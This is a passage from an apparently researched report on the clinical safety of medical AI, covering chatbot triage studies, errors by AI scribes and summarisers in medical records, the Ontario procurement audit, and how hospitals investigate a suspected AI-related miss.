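|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Prose | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84% | 21% |

On the basic variations alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency cases, or 25%. The fair comparison for the 17% is this figure rather than the 52%.

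The answer format greatly affected the emergency rate. When a patient in the re-test described symptoms of ketoacidosis without any measurements, the models' prose answers typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The graders often scored this advice as C ("within 24 to 48 hours") because the scale has no level between that and D ("now"), even though a patient with no meter who followed the advice would go straight to hospital. When the models had to answer the same messages with a letter, they chose D every time.

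OpenAI was therefore right that the format changed the measured rate, but the re-test gives no evidence that ordinary use is safer, since the format closest to ordinary use had the most under-triage. In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had claimed that the models performed better in natural conversation. They based this on 17 scenarios of their own, including an asthma case in which three of the five models mostly failed to choose the letter for emergency care but always recommended emergency care in prose. They withdrew the general claim after the results of the larger test suggested the opposite.

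The asthma attack described without measurements remained a problem in every format. The six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses with the original instructions, and in none when they answered a patient's message in prose. Three physicians working from guidelines had decided that the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department, but a physician who audited the re-test disagreed. The three physicians' decision seems well supported for the version with raised carbon dioxide. The disagreement is easier to understand for the version without measurements, where the patient can still speak in full sentences, and some of ChatGPT Health's 15 misses on that version may be defensible advice.

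The re-test also stopped after one message. In 60% of the prose answers, the advice depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% of the answers included a direct question. No patient could reply, so the graders scored unfinished conversations.

### Psychiatric emergencies and the models' stated confidence

A test with a similar four-level scale produced a much lower miss rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 written cases, from routine problems to emergencies. Another language model turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, and the chatbot chose one of the four levels. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 answers (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time by one level.

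The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent, and the chatbots were least accurate for patients who needed an assessment within a week. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, which is the same trade-off a hospital makes when it sets an alert threshold. A low miss rate alone therefore does not show that a chatbot is better at recognising illness, because the chatbot may just be sending more people to hospital.

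The reasoning behind the 23 misses resembled that in the asthma case. The chatbots often identified severe deterioration but assigned a lower triage level because a familiar warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent.

Here, too, the choice of reference standard changed the result. The main rate uses triage levels set when a language model wrote the cases, which a psychiatrist then checked. The researchers also had 50 clinicians rate the cases, but agreement among the clinicians was only 0.50, compared with 0.90 among the Mount Sinai physicians on the same scale. In cases that at least three-quarters of the raters considered emergencies, the chatbots under-triaged 8.1% of the time. Microsoft, which makes the consumer tool Copilot Health, paid for these ratings and employs two of the paper's authors.

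Prose answers did not raise the miss rate in this study. When the researchers removed the four levels from the instructions and asked for a one-sentence recommendation with a time frame, the chatbots recommended immediate assessment in 96% of emergencies. A one-sentence answer may be less likely to contain the conditional plans that the graders had to interpret in the re-test.

Neither study supports using a model's stated confidence to spot its errors. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between cases. The psychiatric chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

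Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test of OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool for clinicians, on the Mount Sinai cases. It under-triaged 25% of the emergencies presented without measurements and none of those presented with them, or 12.5% overall. ChatGPT Health did slightly worse with measurements than without, so a weakness found in one product may not appear in another, even on the same cases.

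### Tests built from real emergency visits

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test of such tools will be real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better. Two 2026 papers come closer to that test by using records of real emergency visits, but none of the patients in those records used the tools.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools on 10,030 visits from a hospital database. One was a language model with written instructions, and the other used a statistical model to set the urgency and a language model to handle the text. The paper compared each tool's answer with the level a triage nurse had recorded on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

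| | Language model | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57% | 43% |
| Less urgent | 13% | 30% |
| More urgent | 29% | 27% |
| Less urgent, level 1 patients only | 67% | 85% |
| Two or more levels too low, level 1 patients only | 2% | 45% |

The language model under-triaged 13% of all patients but two-thirds of the most urgent (level 1) patients. It put nearly all of those under-triaged level 1 patients at level 2, which is still very urgent. The statistical model made larger errors, putting almost half of the level 1 patients at level 3 or lower. These figures probably understate its errors, because the researchers tested it on the same visits they had used to build it.

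The triage level a nurse recorded is a different kind of reference standard from a panel's view of a written case. The nurse had seen the patient and measured vital signs, while the tools had neither advantage, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that the tool misjudged the information it was given. But someone typing at home would often leave out the same information and could still come to harm. Nurses also make mistakes. A study of more than five million emergency visits, cited in *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), classed 3.3% of them as under-triaged.

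Heerschap and colleagues decided against using what later happened to the patients as their main reference. A patient treated quickly for a life-threatening condition may never need intensive care, which would make a correct emergency rating look excessive. Every patient in their sample was admitted to hospital, so the study cannot show whether the tools would safely tell anyone to stay at home.

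When 40 cases were each run 20 times, the statistical model gave the same urgency level every time, while the language model gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. The statistical model was less accurate despite being more consistent. Resending a patient's message to a language model after an incident may not reproduce the advice the patient received.

Both tools in the 10,030-visit comparison worked from information someone had already collected. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could collect it themselves. They turned 4,041 emergency visits into conversations in which one model asked questions and another played the patient, using only facts from the record. After two questions, the models asking questions had obtained about 19% of the facts the patient could report. This rose to about 53% after six questions and to between 58% and 68% after ten.

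The extra facts made it easier to estimate urgency. A simple statistical model that used the facts gathered by the tenth question matched the nurse's urgency level for 59% of patients, compared with 42% for a program that always picked the most common level. A test that presents a complete case in one message skips the questioning, so it cannot detect a miss caused by a question the tool never asked.

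The models that were better at asking questions were not always better at judging urgency. When all the models were given the same finished conversations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came closest to the nurses' urgency levels. When it had to ask the questions itself, it uncovered fewer facts in ten rounds than five of the other ten models, including a much smaller one that Google had trained for medicine.

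## AI-written medical records: false entries, omissions and how they were found

Even with good questions, a triage tool collects only what the patient remembers and thinks to mention. The medical record supplies the rest, such as earlier diagnoses, current drugs, and what a doctor heard and found at the last visit. Software now drafts part of that record by listening to consultations or summarising letters from other providers. The documented cases involve false and missing entries. No one has described a missed diagnosis in these cases, and most involved no physical harm.

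### A false record in London

In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reconstructs the case of a healthy man in his mid-twenties from the man's account and medical records.

1. The man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.
2. Around the same time, a new entry appeared in his medical record, labelled as a summary "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from the company Anima Health. It suggests a summary and diagnosis codes for documents that arrive at a GP practice, and staff are supposed to check them. It was summarising a document here, not working as an AI scribe.
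3. The summary left out the tonsillitis. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath, with likely angina from coronary artery disease as the cause. It also listed type 2 diabetes, diagnosed late in 2024, and several drugs with their doses. None of this was true. The document's address was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City, with an invented postcode.
4. A medical summariser, the member of staff checking the entry, noticed the mistakes and began to correct them. According to the NHS account, the summariser was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.
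5. The man received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He opened it late one evening and briefly worried that he had the disease, then decided it must be a clerical error.
6. The next day he had a routine blood test that he had already booked. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his notes and found the AI-generated summaries.
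7. He requested his full record and traced the diabetes diagnosis to the Annie entry.

The harm Nolan describes is an evening's worry and an unnecessary invitation. As far as the article shows, the patient was not given the wrong treatment. Nolan presumes that the false entry triggered the invitation, which is very likely, since that entry introduced the diabetes diagnosis.

He found the error quickly because patients with diabetes on their record are sent screening letters. The false angina diagnosis might have stayed in his record for years. If he had later gone to an emergency department with chest pain, a doctor who saw coronary disease in his history might have concentrated on his heart and been slower to consider a blood clot in the lung.

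The label on the entry also mattered, because without it he and the nurse would have had no reason to suspect that software had put the wrong diagnosis in the record.

### Human error or a predictable slip

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke to Fortune for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said that the practice made limited use of supervised AI, that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before filing it. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee added that many elderly or less literate patients might never know anything was wrong.

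The two descriptions are compatible. A person saved the wrong version, but this did harm only because that version contained two diseases the patient did not have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff accidentally save the uncorrected draft once in every 1,000 documents. If one draft in 100 contains a false diagnosis, the practice will file one false diagnosis per 100,000 documents through this slip. If one draft in 10 does, the same rate of staff error will lead it to file ten.

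The summariser had also noticed the error, which was the hard part of the job, so automation bias does not explain this case. The failure came afterwards, when the software still allowed someone to file the uncorrected draft. A systems-based investigation would examine how the screen presented the two versions, whether the software could have required separate confirmation before adding a long-term disease to a record, and how often staff at the practice were interrupted.

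Noble's account does not explain where the false content came from. An address in "Health City" looks like sample text, so the model may have filled in an example instead of summarising the real letter, or someone may have given it a test document. Anima Health did not respond to Fortune's questions. Noble called the incident a one-off, which is hard to assess. The practice could have checked with a look-back review, searching its other records for "Health City", but Nolan's article does not mention one.

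None of this shows that Annie makes more mistakes than a person who summarises letters unaided. Administrators also make serious errors. HSSIB's investigators heard, for example, that requests in general practice had been pasted into the wrong patient's notes. But a person is unlikely to invent a hospital, even when tired, and procedures designed to catch ordinary clerical errors may not suit software that makes this kind of mistake.

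### Errors that patients and doctors noticed

Healthwatch England began to study AI scribes after patients reported errors in their records. Its publication *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes one such account, shown in the first row of the table. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which relies on a Guardian report, describes four more that Healthwatch England collected.

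| What the scribe did | Harm described |
|---|---|
| Gave a misdiagnosis, which the patient, a healthcare professional, noticed | Distress; staff eventually corrected the summary |
| Recorded demyelination, nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, when the test result read "null demyelination" | The patient was told of a condition the test had not found; no physical harm described |
| Replaced a prescribed drug with one that has a similar name | None described |
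| Left out a consultant's instruction to request a repeat prescription for migraine medication | None described |
| Recorded that the doctor had told the patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed | None described |

The first two rows could be about the same patient. The Next Web says that in these cases the scribe got a real sentence slightly wrong and did not invent a fact. That fits the demyelination case, but not the Prozac entry, which has no basis in the consultation as described.

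No one has described a missed diagnosis resulting from any of these errors. The demyelination error caused a false alarm, and false alarms tend to come to light because they upset people. If a scribe instead turns a suspicious finding into a normal one by dropping a word, the patient receives good news and has little reason to query it.

The 44 stories Healthwatch England received came from people who chose to write in, so they cannot show how common errors are. One patient's clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Another patient, who has a communication disability, found AI-generated notes in the NHS App that did not match what the patient had meant to say. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes.

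Patients also cannot attribute an error to a scribe they don't know about. In April 2026, YouGov polled 4,039 adults for Healthwatch England. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably involved no scribe, but the poll could not distinguish them from appointments where staff used one without mentioning it.

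AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes examples published by Avant, an Australian medical insurer. One scribe documented a neurological examination that never took place, and another recorded a prescription for an oral contraceptive as being for a male patient. The contraceptive entry is an obvious error. The false examination entry is more dangerous, because a later doctor assessing weakness in an arm might treat it as evidence that the patient's nerves were normal on the day of the entry. Neither example establishes that a patient was harmed.

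### Why omissions are harder to notice than inventions

A clinician checking an AI-written draft can notice a false entry by reading it, such as Prozac listed for a patient who does not take it. If the draft leaves out breathlessness that the patient mentioned, everything in it may still be true, so the clinician must remember the conversation and compare it with the note to notice the omission. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) distinguishes recognising an error from recalling a missing detail, and warns that recall becomes harder when clinicians check their notes after seeing several more patients.

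Using a scribe may itself weaken that memory. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* mentions clinicians who do not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. These individual reports do not measure how often this happens, or how often doctors forget patients after typing the notes themselves.

A patient might not notice an omission either. Someone reading a letter about a knee problem expects it to cover only the knee, so they may not find it odd that a passing remark about breathing is missing. By contrast, the patient in Healthwatch England's example of a misdiagnosis had professional knowledge and was reacting to a visible error.

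Automated checks can also miss omissions. A program can check each statement in a note against the transcript, but an omitted symptom leaves no statement to check. To detect the gap, the program would first have to list everything in the conversation that belonged in the note, which requires clinical judgement. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a checker that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries of hospital stays, but that figure does not cover anything the summaries left out.

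### How an error spreads after the clinician signs

A signed note becomes a source for other documents. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) argues that researchers should follow errors beyond the draft, because later notes copy earlier ones, referrals summarise them, and orders, billing codes, registries and other AI tools draw on them. The letter presents no new data, but the problem was familiar before AI scribes existed, since clinicians have long copied text from one note to the next.

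In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman sees her GP about knee pain and mentions that she gets breathless on the stairs. The AI scribe's draft note covers the knee but leaves out the breathlessness. The GP checks the note at the end of the morning, notices no errors and signs it. The practice's software uses the note to draft a referral to an orthopaedic surgeon, who copies the history into the hospital record.

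Six months later she sends the practice an online request about tiredness. An AI summary of her record shows knee arthritis and no heart or lung symptoms, and the practice marks her request as routine. If she has heart failure, the practice has under-triaged her because a note about her knee was missing one sentence.

By then, the GP's note, the referral and the hospital record all omit the patient's breathlessness. A doctor could take this as agreement between three clinicians, although the history in the referral and the hospital record came from the GP's note. Correcting that note would not correct the other two documents unless someone also found and changed them.

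An invented diagnosis can spread in the same way, but it has more chances of being noticed than a missing symptom, which triggers no letter or prescription. The false diabetes entry in the London case probably led to an invitation, and a false drug entry may prompt a pharmacist to ask a question.

### What the studies measured

Biro's study tested two commercial AI scribes on simulated visits. The researchers transcribed 11 real outpatient visits and turned them into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident (a doctor in specialist training) read the physician's while a scribe was running. Two residents read each script with each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers sorted the errors into four types.

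| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Addition of inappropriate or irrelevant information | 3 | 7 |
| Incorrect information | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

The residents found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 88 of them were omissions. Thirteen of the 44 drafts had no errors, so Raj Ratwani's remark about multiple errors in each encounter is true of this study, which he co-wrote, only on average. The paper does not rate the severity of the errors. One draft did not record which ear an examination finding referred to, and some of the irrelevant text was technically correct.

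Omissions were probably easier to find than they would be in a clinic, because the residents had read the conversation from a page. But the speech was clearer and more uniform than in a real consultation, which may have helped the scribes.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Taylor, Jost and colleagues, examines notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to assess 20 drafts from their own clinics, but most assessed fewer, and the results cover 356 notes (4.7% of the total). The physicians checked each draft for four kinds of error and rated its potential for harm, if left uncorrected, from 0 to 5.

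| | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 (12%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. One draft stated that a patient had diabetes, the same false diagnosis as in the London record. Another left out a change of medication and the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, which can be early signs of cancer. A third did not mention a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

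Invented information was less common than omissions, but physicians rated it as serious about twice as often, in 22% of the notes that contained it compared with 11% of the notes with omissions. The counts behind these percentages are small. The physicians worked mostly from memory, a median of four hours after the visit, so they could rate only the omissions they remembered. The true number of omissions is probably higher than 64.

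If the 5.3% applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained a potentially serious error. This estimate is rough at best, because the physicians were volunteers who assessed as many notes as they chose. The study also covered drafts before correction and did not follow patients, so it cannot show how many errors stayed in the record or harmed anyone.

The scribe's manufacturer supplied data on editing for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (15%) unchanged. They may have read those 143 notes and found nothing to correct, because 68% of the assessed notes raised no concerns and the unchanged ones could all have been good drafts. The differences between physicians are harder to explain by the quality of the drafts, since one physician changed an average of 2% of the words and another changed 69%.

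The third study, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), analysed comments about a scribe from the company Abridge. Physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, sent the comments while they worked, between June 2024 and October 2025. Software grouped similar comments and the researchers labelled the groups. They excluded 77 comments about matters such as feature requests, which left 390.

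The largest group, 72 comments, concerned medication, including wrong names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for changing a dose gradually. Others described missing diagnoses, conditions the patient did not have, and confusion between what the patient said and what a relative said. Of the 390 comments, 34 were mainly about formatting and organisation, so not every comment in this "safety" set describes a danger to a patient.

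The comments covered 467 of 50,123 encounters (0.9%). This figure does not show the error rate, because 415 of the 470 physicians never commented and one physician wrote 151 of the comments. A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to come mostly from one specialist. Dai and colleagues treat their findings as signs that problems exist, and note that physicians may correct errors without reporting them.

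A comparison with the Davis pilot suggests that many flaws go unreported. Physicians there had at least one concern about 32% of the drafts they assessed. If the San Francisco drafts were similar, about 16,000 of them had a flaw that a physician would have noted when asked, and physicians commented on about one in 34 of those. The two hospitals may have used different products, so the true ratio could be quite different. Even so, the difference would have to be very large for voluntary comments to be a usable count of errors.

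### How the counting method changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. The researchers wrote 40 of these, and the rest were either recordings of British GPs with actors as patients or taken from a set of US outpatient encounters. An AI model searched the 565 notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each important error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31%).

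Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing a rash. The case that Australian doctors reported, in which a note recorded a neurological examination that never happened, was therefore probably not isolated.

The researchers then changed only the instructions to the reviewing model. Under a strict instruction to refute every error it defensibly could, the model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 possible errors, compared with 79% under a lenient instruction. Depending on the instruction, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed error.

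Two clinicians checked samples of the confirmed errors and agreed with 32 of 33. One of them also reviewed nine errors that the models had rated as important and then rejected, and judged all nine to be real errors. The strict count of 31% therefore leaves out some real errors. It may also overstate the rate in practice, because the scribes had no access to a patient record, which hospitals often provide. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, which a record would have prevented, the rate fell to 25%.

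The choice of reviewer and standard may also explain why studies disagree about omissions.

| | Who looked for errors | Notes with an error | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | Residents who had read the script aloud | 70% | 69% |
| Taylor and colleagues | The physician who saw the patient | 32% | 45% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models with the full transcript | 31% | 23% |

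The Davis study counted each type of error at most once per note, while the other two studies could count the same type several times. The Davis results are much closer to those of Fox and colleagues when both are given as the share of notes with an error. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15% of notes, and the Davis study found them in 18%. A hospital that compares two manufacturers' error rates without knowing how each was counted could easily choose the worse product.

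These figures also need to be compared with those for clinicians' own notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study by employees of an AI scribe manufacturer that found invented information in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. In another study they cite, blinded raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standardised cases and scored the human notes higher in every respect.

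Doctors who use scribes are often more positive. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK GPs, included 141 who used a scribe. Of these, 55% rated its notes as better than standard ones, but 32% reported that errors occurred often or always. Both can be true if the scribe writes a fuller note than a hurried GP would but adds mistakes the GP would not have made. The ratings also come only from current users, so they leave out GPs who tried a scribe and stopped.

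### What Ontario's auditor found

The government of Ontario, Canada, tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews the purchasing process of Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, including comments from the medical professionals who evaluated the products. The auditor did not run new tests.

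Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings of consultations. The companies ran the recordings through their own software, submitted the notes and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The evaluators then judged whether each note was accurate and complete. They found problems with all 20 of the products that Supply Ontario approved:

- Nine invented information. Some notes included referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and one example was the statement "no masses found" when the recording contained no discussion of masses.
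- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

"No masses found" is the error most likely to contribute to a missed diagnosis. A doctor who later sees the patient about a lump might conclude that it appeared after that visit, or that someone had already checked for one.

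The test's percentages, such as the 60% of products that got a drug wrong, are not error rates for ordinary use. Every product processed the same two conversations, so a single drug name that was hard to make out could account for most of the 12 failures. The test may also have understated errors, because no evaluator watched the software run, and the auditor pointed out that a company could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. The recordings were simulated, and the audit does not identify any patient who came to harm.

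Accuracy had little influence on which products passed.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score of approved products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Bidders needed 371 points for approval, and no criterion had a minimum score. A product with no points for accuracy could still score 510, so a company with a strong local presence could win approval for a scribe whose notes had failed both tests.

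Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. At the mandatory stage, however, the companies themselves attested that their products met the requirements, including the ability to produce comprehensive notes. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future.

The province relied on doctors to catch errors that the tests had not prevented. OntarioMD, an organisation involved in the procurement, had issued guidelines on reviewing the notes, but the software did not have to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed them. After the audit, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said that practitioners will always review the notes before a decision is made (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription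 tool*, 2026). The London practice also required practitioners to review the notes. Supply Ontario has agreed to find out whether future contracts could require a confirmation step. This would record that a doctor clicked a button but could not show how carefully the doctor had read the note.

A group of doctors who use scribes thought news coverage had focused on the wrong finding. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the most significant problem was the agency's reliance on companies' unverified claims about themselves. The accuracy test supports their point because it was one of the few times the agency collected its own evidence, and it revealed problems that the companies' statements had not.

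### HSSIB's investigation of scribes in hospitals

HSSIB has since begun to investigate these tools. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported the launch on 6 August 2026. The investigation concerns acute hospital care for adults, so a case like the London one, which arose in general practice, falls outside its main focus.

HSSIB opened its investigation, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, partly because national bodies and others had told it about potential safety problems. Its other reasons were that hospitals were adopting AI scribes at an accelerating rate while research and national programmes concentrated on efficiency, and that the NHS's ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents seemed too immature to be relied on to detect new risks. The investigation did not begin with a death, as an inquest does, and HSSIB's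 announcement does not describe an injured patient.

The investigators intend to find out how AI scribes have contributed or may contribute to patient harm, what safety risks they carry, and who people locally and nationally understand to be accountable for the scribes' safety. The question of accountability is directly relevant to the London case, where the NHS attributed the error to a member of staff and the manufacturer did not comment.

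HSSIB plans to use an analysis framework "developed for generic AI systems". The announcement does not describe the framework's steps or how it differs from the methods HSSIB used for online consultation tools. It would be useful for the framework to cover software changes, because a product may no longer behave as it did on the day of an error. Fox and colleagues, for example, could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only date the notes.

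HSSIB has already found weaknesses in how the NHS oversees other clinical software. In a May 2026 report on electronic prescribing systems, it concluded that national checks do not adequately oversee whether organisations comply with digital safety standards, according to Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS from compliance questions to formal investigation*.

The report on scribes is due in summer 2027. HSSIB has asked patients, families and staff to send in their experiences before then, which should reveal errors they noticed. To find omissions that went unnoticed, the investigators would need to compare signed notes with any recordings or transcripts of the consultations that the hospitals have kept.

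## How a suspected miss is investigated

Most of the public cases provide evidence from either the software or the people who used it, but not both. An investigator needs both, and an invented case shows how to combine them.

The patient and hospital in this example are invented, as are the figures about them. A 61-year-old man comes to an emergency department on a Saturday evening with chest pain. An AI triage tool suggests level 4 on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and the nurse accepts it. Four hours later he collapses in the waiting room. A CT scan shows an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours. Surgeons repair the tear, but he has had a stroke.

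### How the tool comes under suspicion

The doctor who treated the man files an incident report on Sunday. She blames the crowded waiting room and doesn't mention the tool, because her patient list showed only "level 4" and she assumed the nurse had chosen it.

Hospitals have begun to add ways of reporting AI problems. According to Healthcare Innovation, Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, has added an AI flag to its incident reports, and clinicians who understand AI help review some of the reported events. These clinicians look for the root cause with the people responsible for the tool but reach their own conclusion. Duke has a separate inbox for problems that are not about safety.

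MedStar Health's reporting system also lets staff indicate a possible AI problem. MedStar's Raj Ratwani called this "a weak solution", because staff may blame the problem on something else. The doctor in the invented case would not have used MedStar's option or Duke's flag. Duke's reviewers might still have recognised the tool's role, but only if someone had sent them the report. MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools at regular intervals, which would not depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

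Evidence from England supports Ratwani's doubts. The NHS's national system for recording safety events accepts reports about any digital technology, including AI. Investigators searched that system for HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report on software that is mostly not AI, and found 127 reports that attributed an incident to prescribing software. The reports revealed little about how the software had contributed. Staff had left many questions unanswered, and some reports did not make clear what had happened. HSSIB suggests that people may not recognise the software's role when they write the report, so they leave out details investigators would later need.

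Staff can also report a problem to an outside body. Since 1972, the US patient safety organisation ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices and technology. The network now covers AI errors too, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 26 August 2026). ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. A network like this can connect similar errors at two hospitals whose staff don't know about each other's cases.

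Promising a reply to staff who report may matter as much as adding the new category. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the NHS. In one, only 28% of staff who had reported an incident had heard what happened as a result, and 60% had seen similar incidents again. Several found that a lack of feedback discouraged people from reporting.

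ECRI still depends on people to suspect that the AI is wrong. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, which is a notable share for people in these jobs. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small and selective to give a rate for hospitals in general.

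A hospital could avoid relying on suspicion by automatically attaching to each incident report a list of the AI tools that processed the patient's data. In the invented case, a safety manager has to ask on Monday morning how the man was assigned level 4, and someone in IT tells her about the tool.

### Preserving what the tool received and produced

The manager immediately asks the IT department and the manufacturer to save four things:

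- the information the tool received about the man, with the time of each entry
- the score, the suggested level and the cut-offs between levels
- the version of the model and the hospital's own settings
- a copy of the nurse's screen and a record of what she selected

She has little time, because the hospital's system deletes these logs after 30 days and the manufacturer is due to install a new version of the tool on Thursday. Once the new version is installed, the hospital may no longer be able to reproduce Saturday's result.

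Hospitals cannot assume that anyone else is tracking software versions. Several NHS organisations told HSSIB that they received a safety case, the documented argument that a product is safe, when they bought prescribing software. After an upgrade, the manufacturer sometimes sent only a note listing the changes.

Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026) argue in a letter to a medical journal, *After harm involving AI*, that clinical AI may require new duties to log what a tool does, keep the logs and give investigators access. In their view, investigators need enough evidence to reconstruct how the clinician, the tool and the surroundings worked together during care. They don't need to examine every internal calculation, just as they don't need complete access to a clinician's thoughts. The letter offers no data, but its standard is realistic, since even the manufacturer may be unable to explain in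 clinical terms why a model produced a particular score.

The manager puts the records in order:

| Time | What happened | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 18:21 | The nurse types "chest pain, now eased" and enters the man's pulse and blood pressure | Triage form |
| 18:22 | The tool suggests level 4, which appears on the screen already selected | Tool's log and screen copy |
| 18:23 | The nurse accepts level 4 | Log of staff actions |
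| 18:40 | The man's wife says the pain was sudden and tearing and went through to his back, and the nurse adds this to his notes | Patient record |
| 22:20 | The man collapses | Patient record |

Sudden, tearing pain that spreads to the back is a classic symptom of aortic dissection. The nurse recorded it 18 minutes after the tool produced its score, and the log contains no second score.

### What the nurse knew at the time

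The records can't show why the nurse left the man at level 4 after she heard about the tearing pain. NHS England's *Patient safety incident investigation* (2022) advises investigators to find out why a decision made sense to the people involved, given what they knew. It calls this the "view from inside the tunnel". It also warns that nobody can look back without bias once they know the outcome, and that people's memories of an incident are already filtered.

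The manager therefore interviews the nurse and asks her to show how she normally uses the tool. She explains that she expected the level to change by itself if her new note was important, because the alerts on the wards work that way. When the level didn't change, she assumed it already accounted for the note. To change the level herself, she would have had to type a reason, and 43 people were waiting.

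In a written statement, she might have said only that she had triaged the patient using the approved system. That would have been true, but it would have left out the mistaken assumption central to the case. HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* found in 2025 that many NHS organisations still rely on such statements, mainly for lack of time. HSSIB based the report on interviews with its own investigators and teachers, who work with many NHS safety teams but are not a neutral sample.

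### Root cause analysis and its critics

An investigator has to use these facts to explain the miss, and the choice of method affects which facts seem relevant. For years, the usual method was root cause analysis, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power developed to study failures, according to *Investigating the investigations*. The team reconstructs the event and looks for its underlying causes. In a survey that Louch and colleagues cite, 27 of 29 English mental health trusts named root cause analysis as their main method for investigating serious incidents.

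In the simplest form of the analysis, the team asks "why?" repeatedly. The man waited because he was at level 4. He was at level 4 because the nurse accepted the tool's suggestion. The tool suggested level 4 because it did not have the later note, and it never used that note because the software scores each patient only once. The team might stop there and name this one-time scoring as the root cause.

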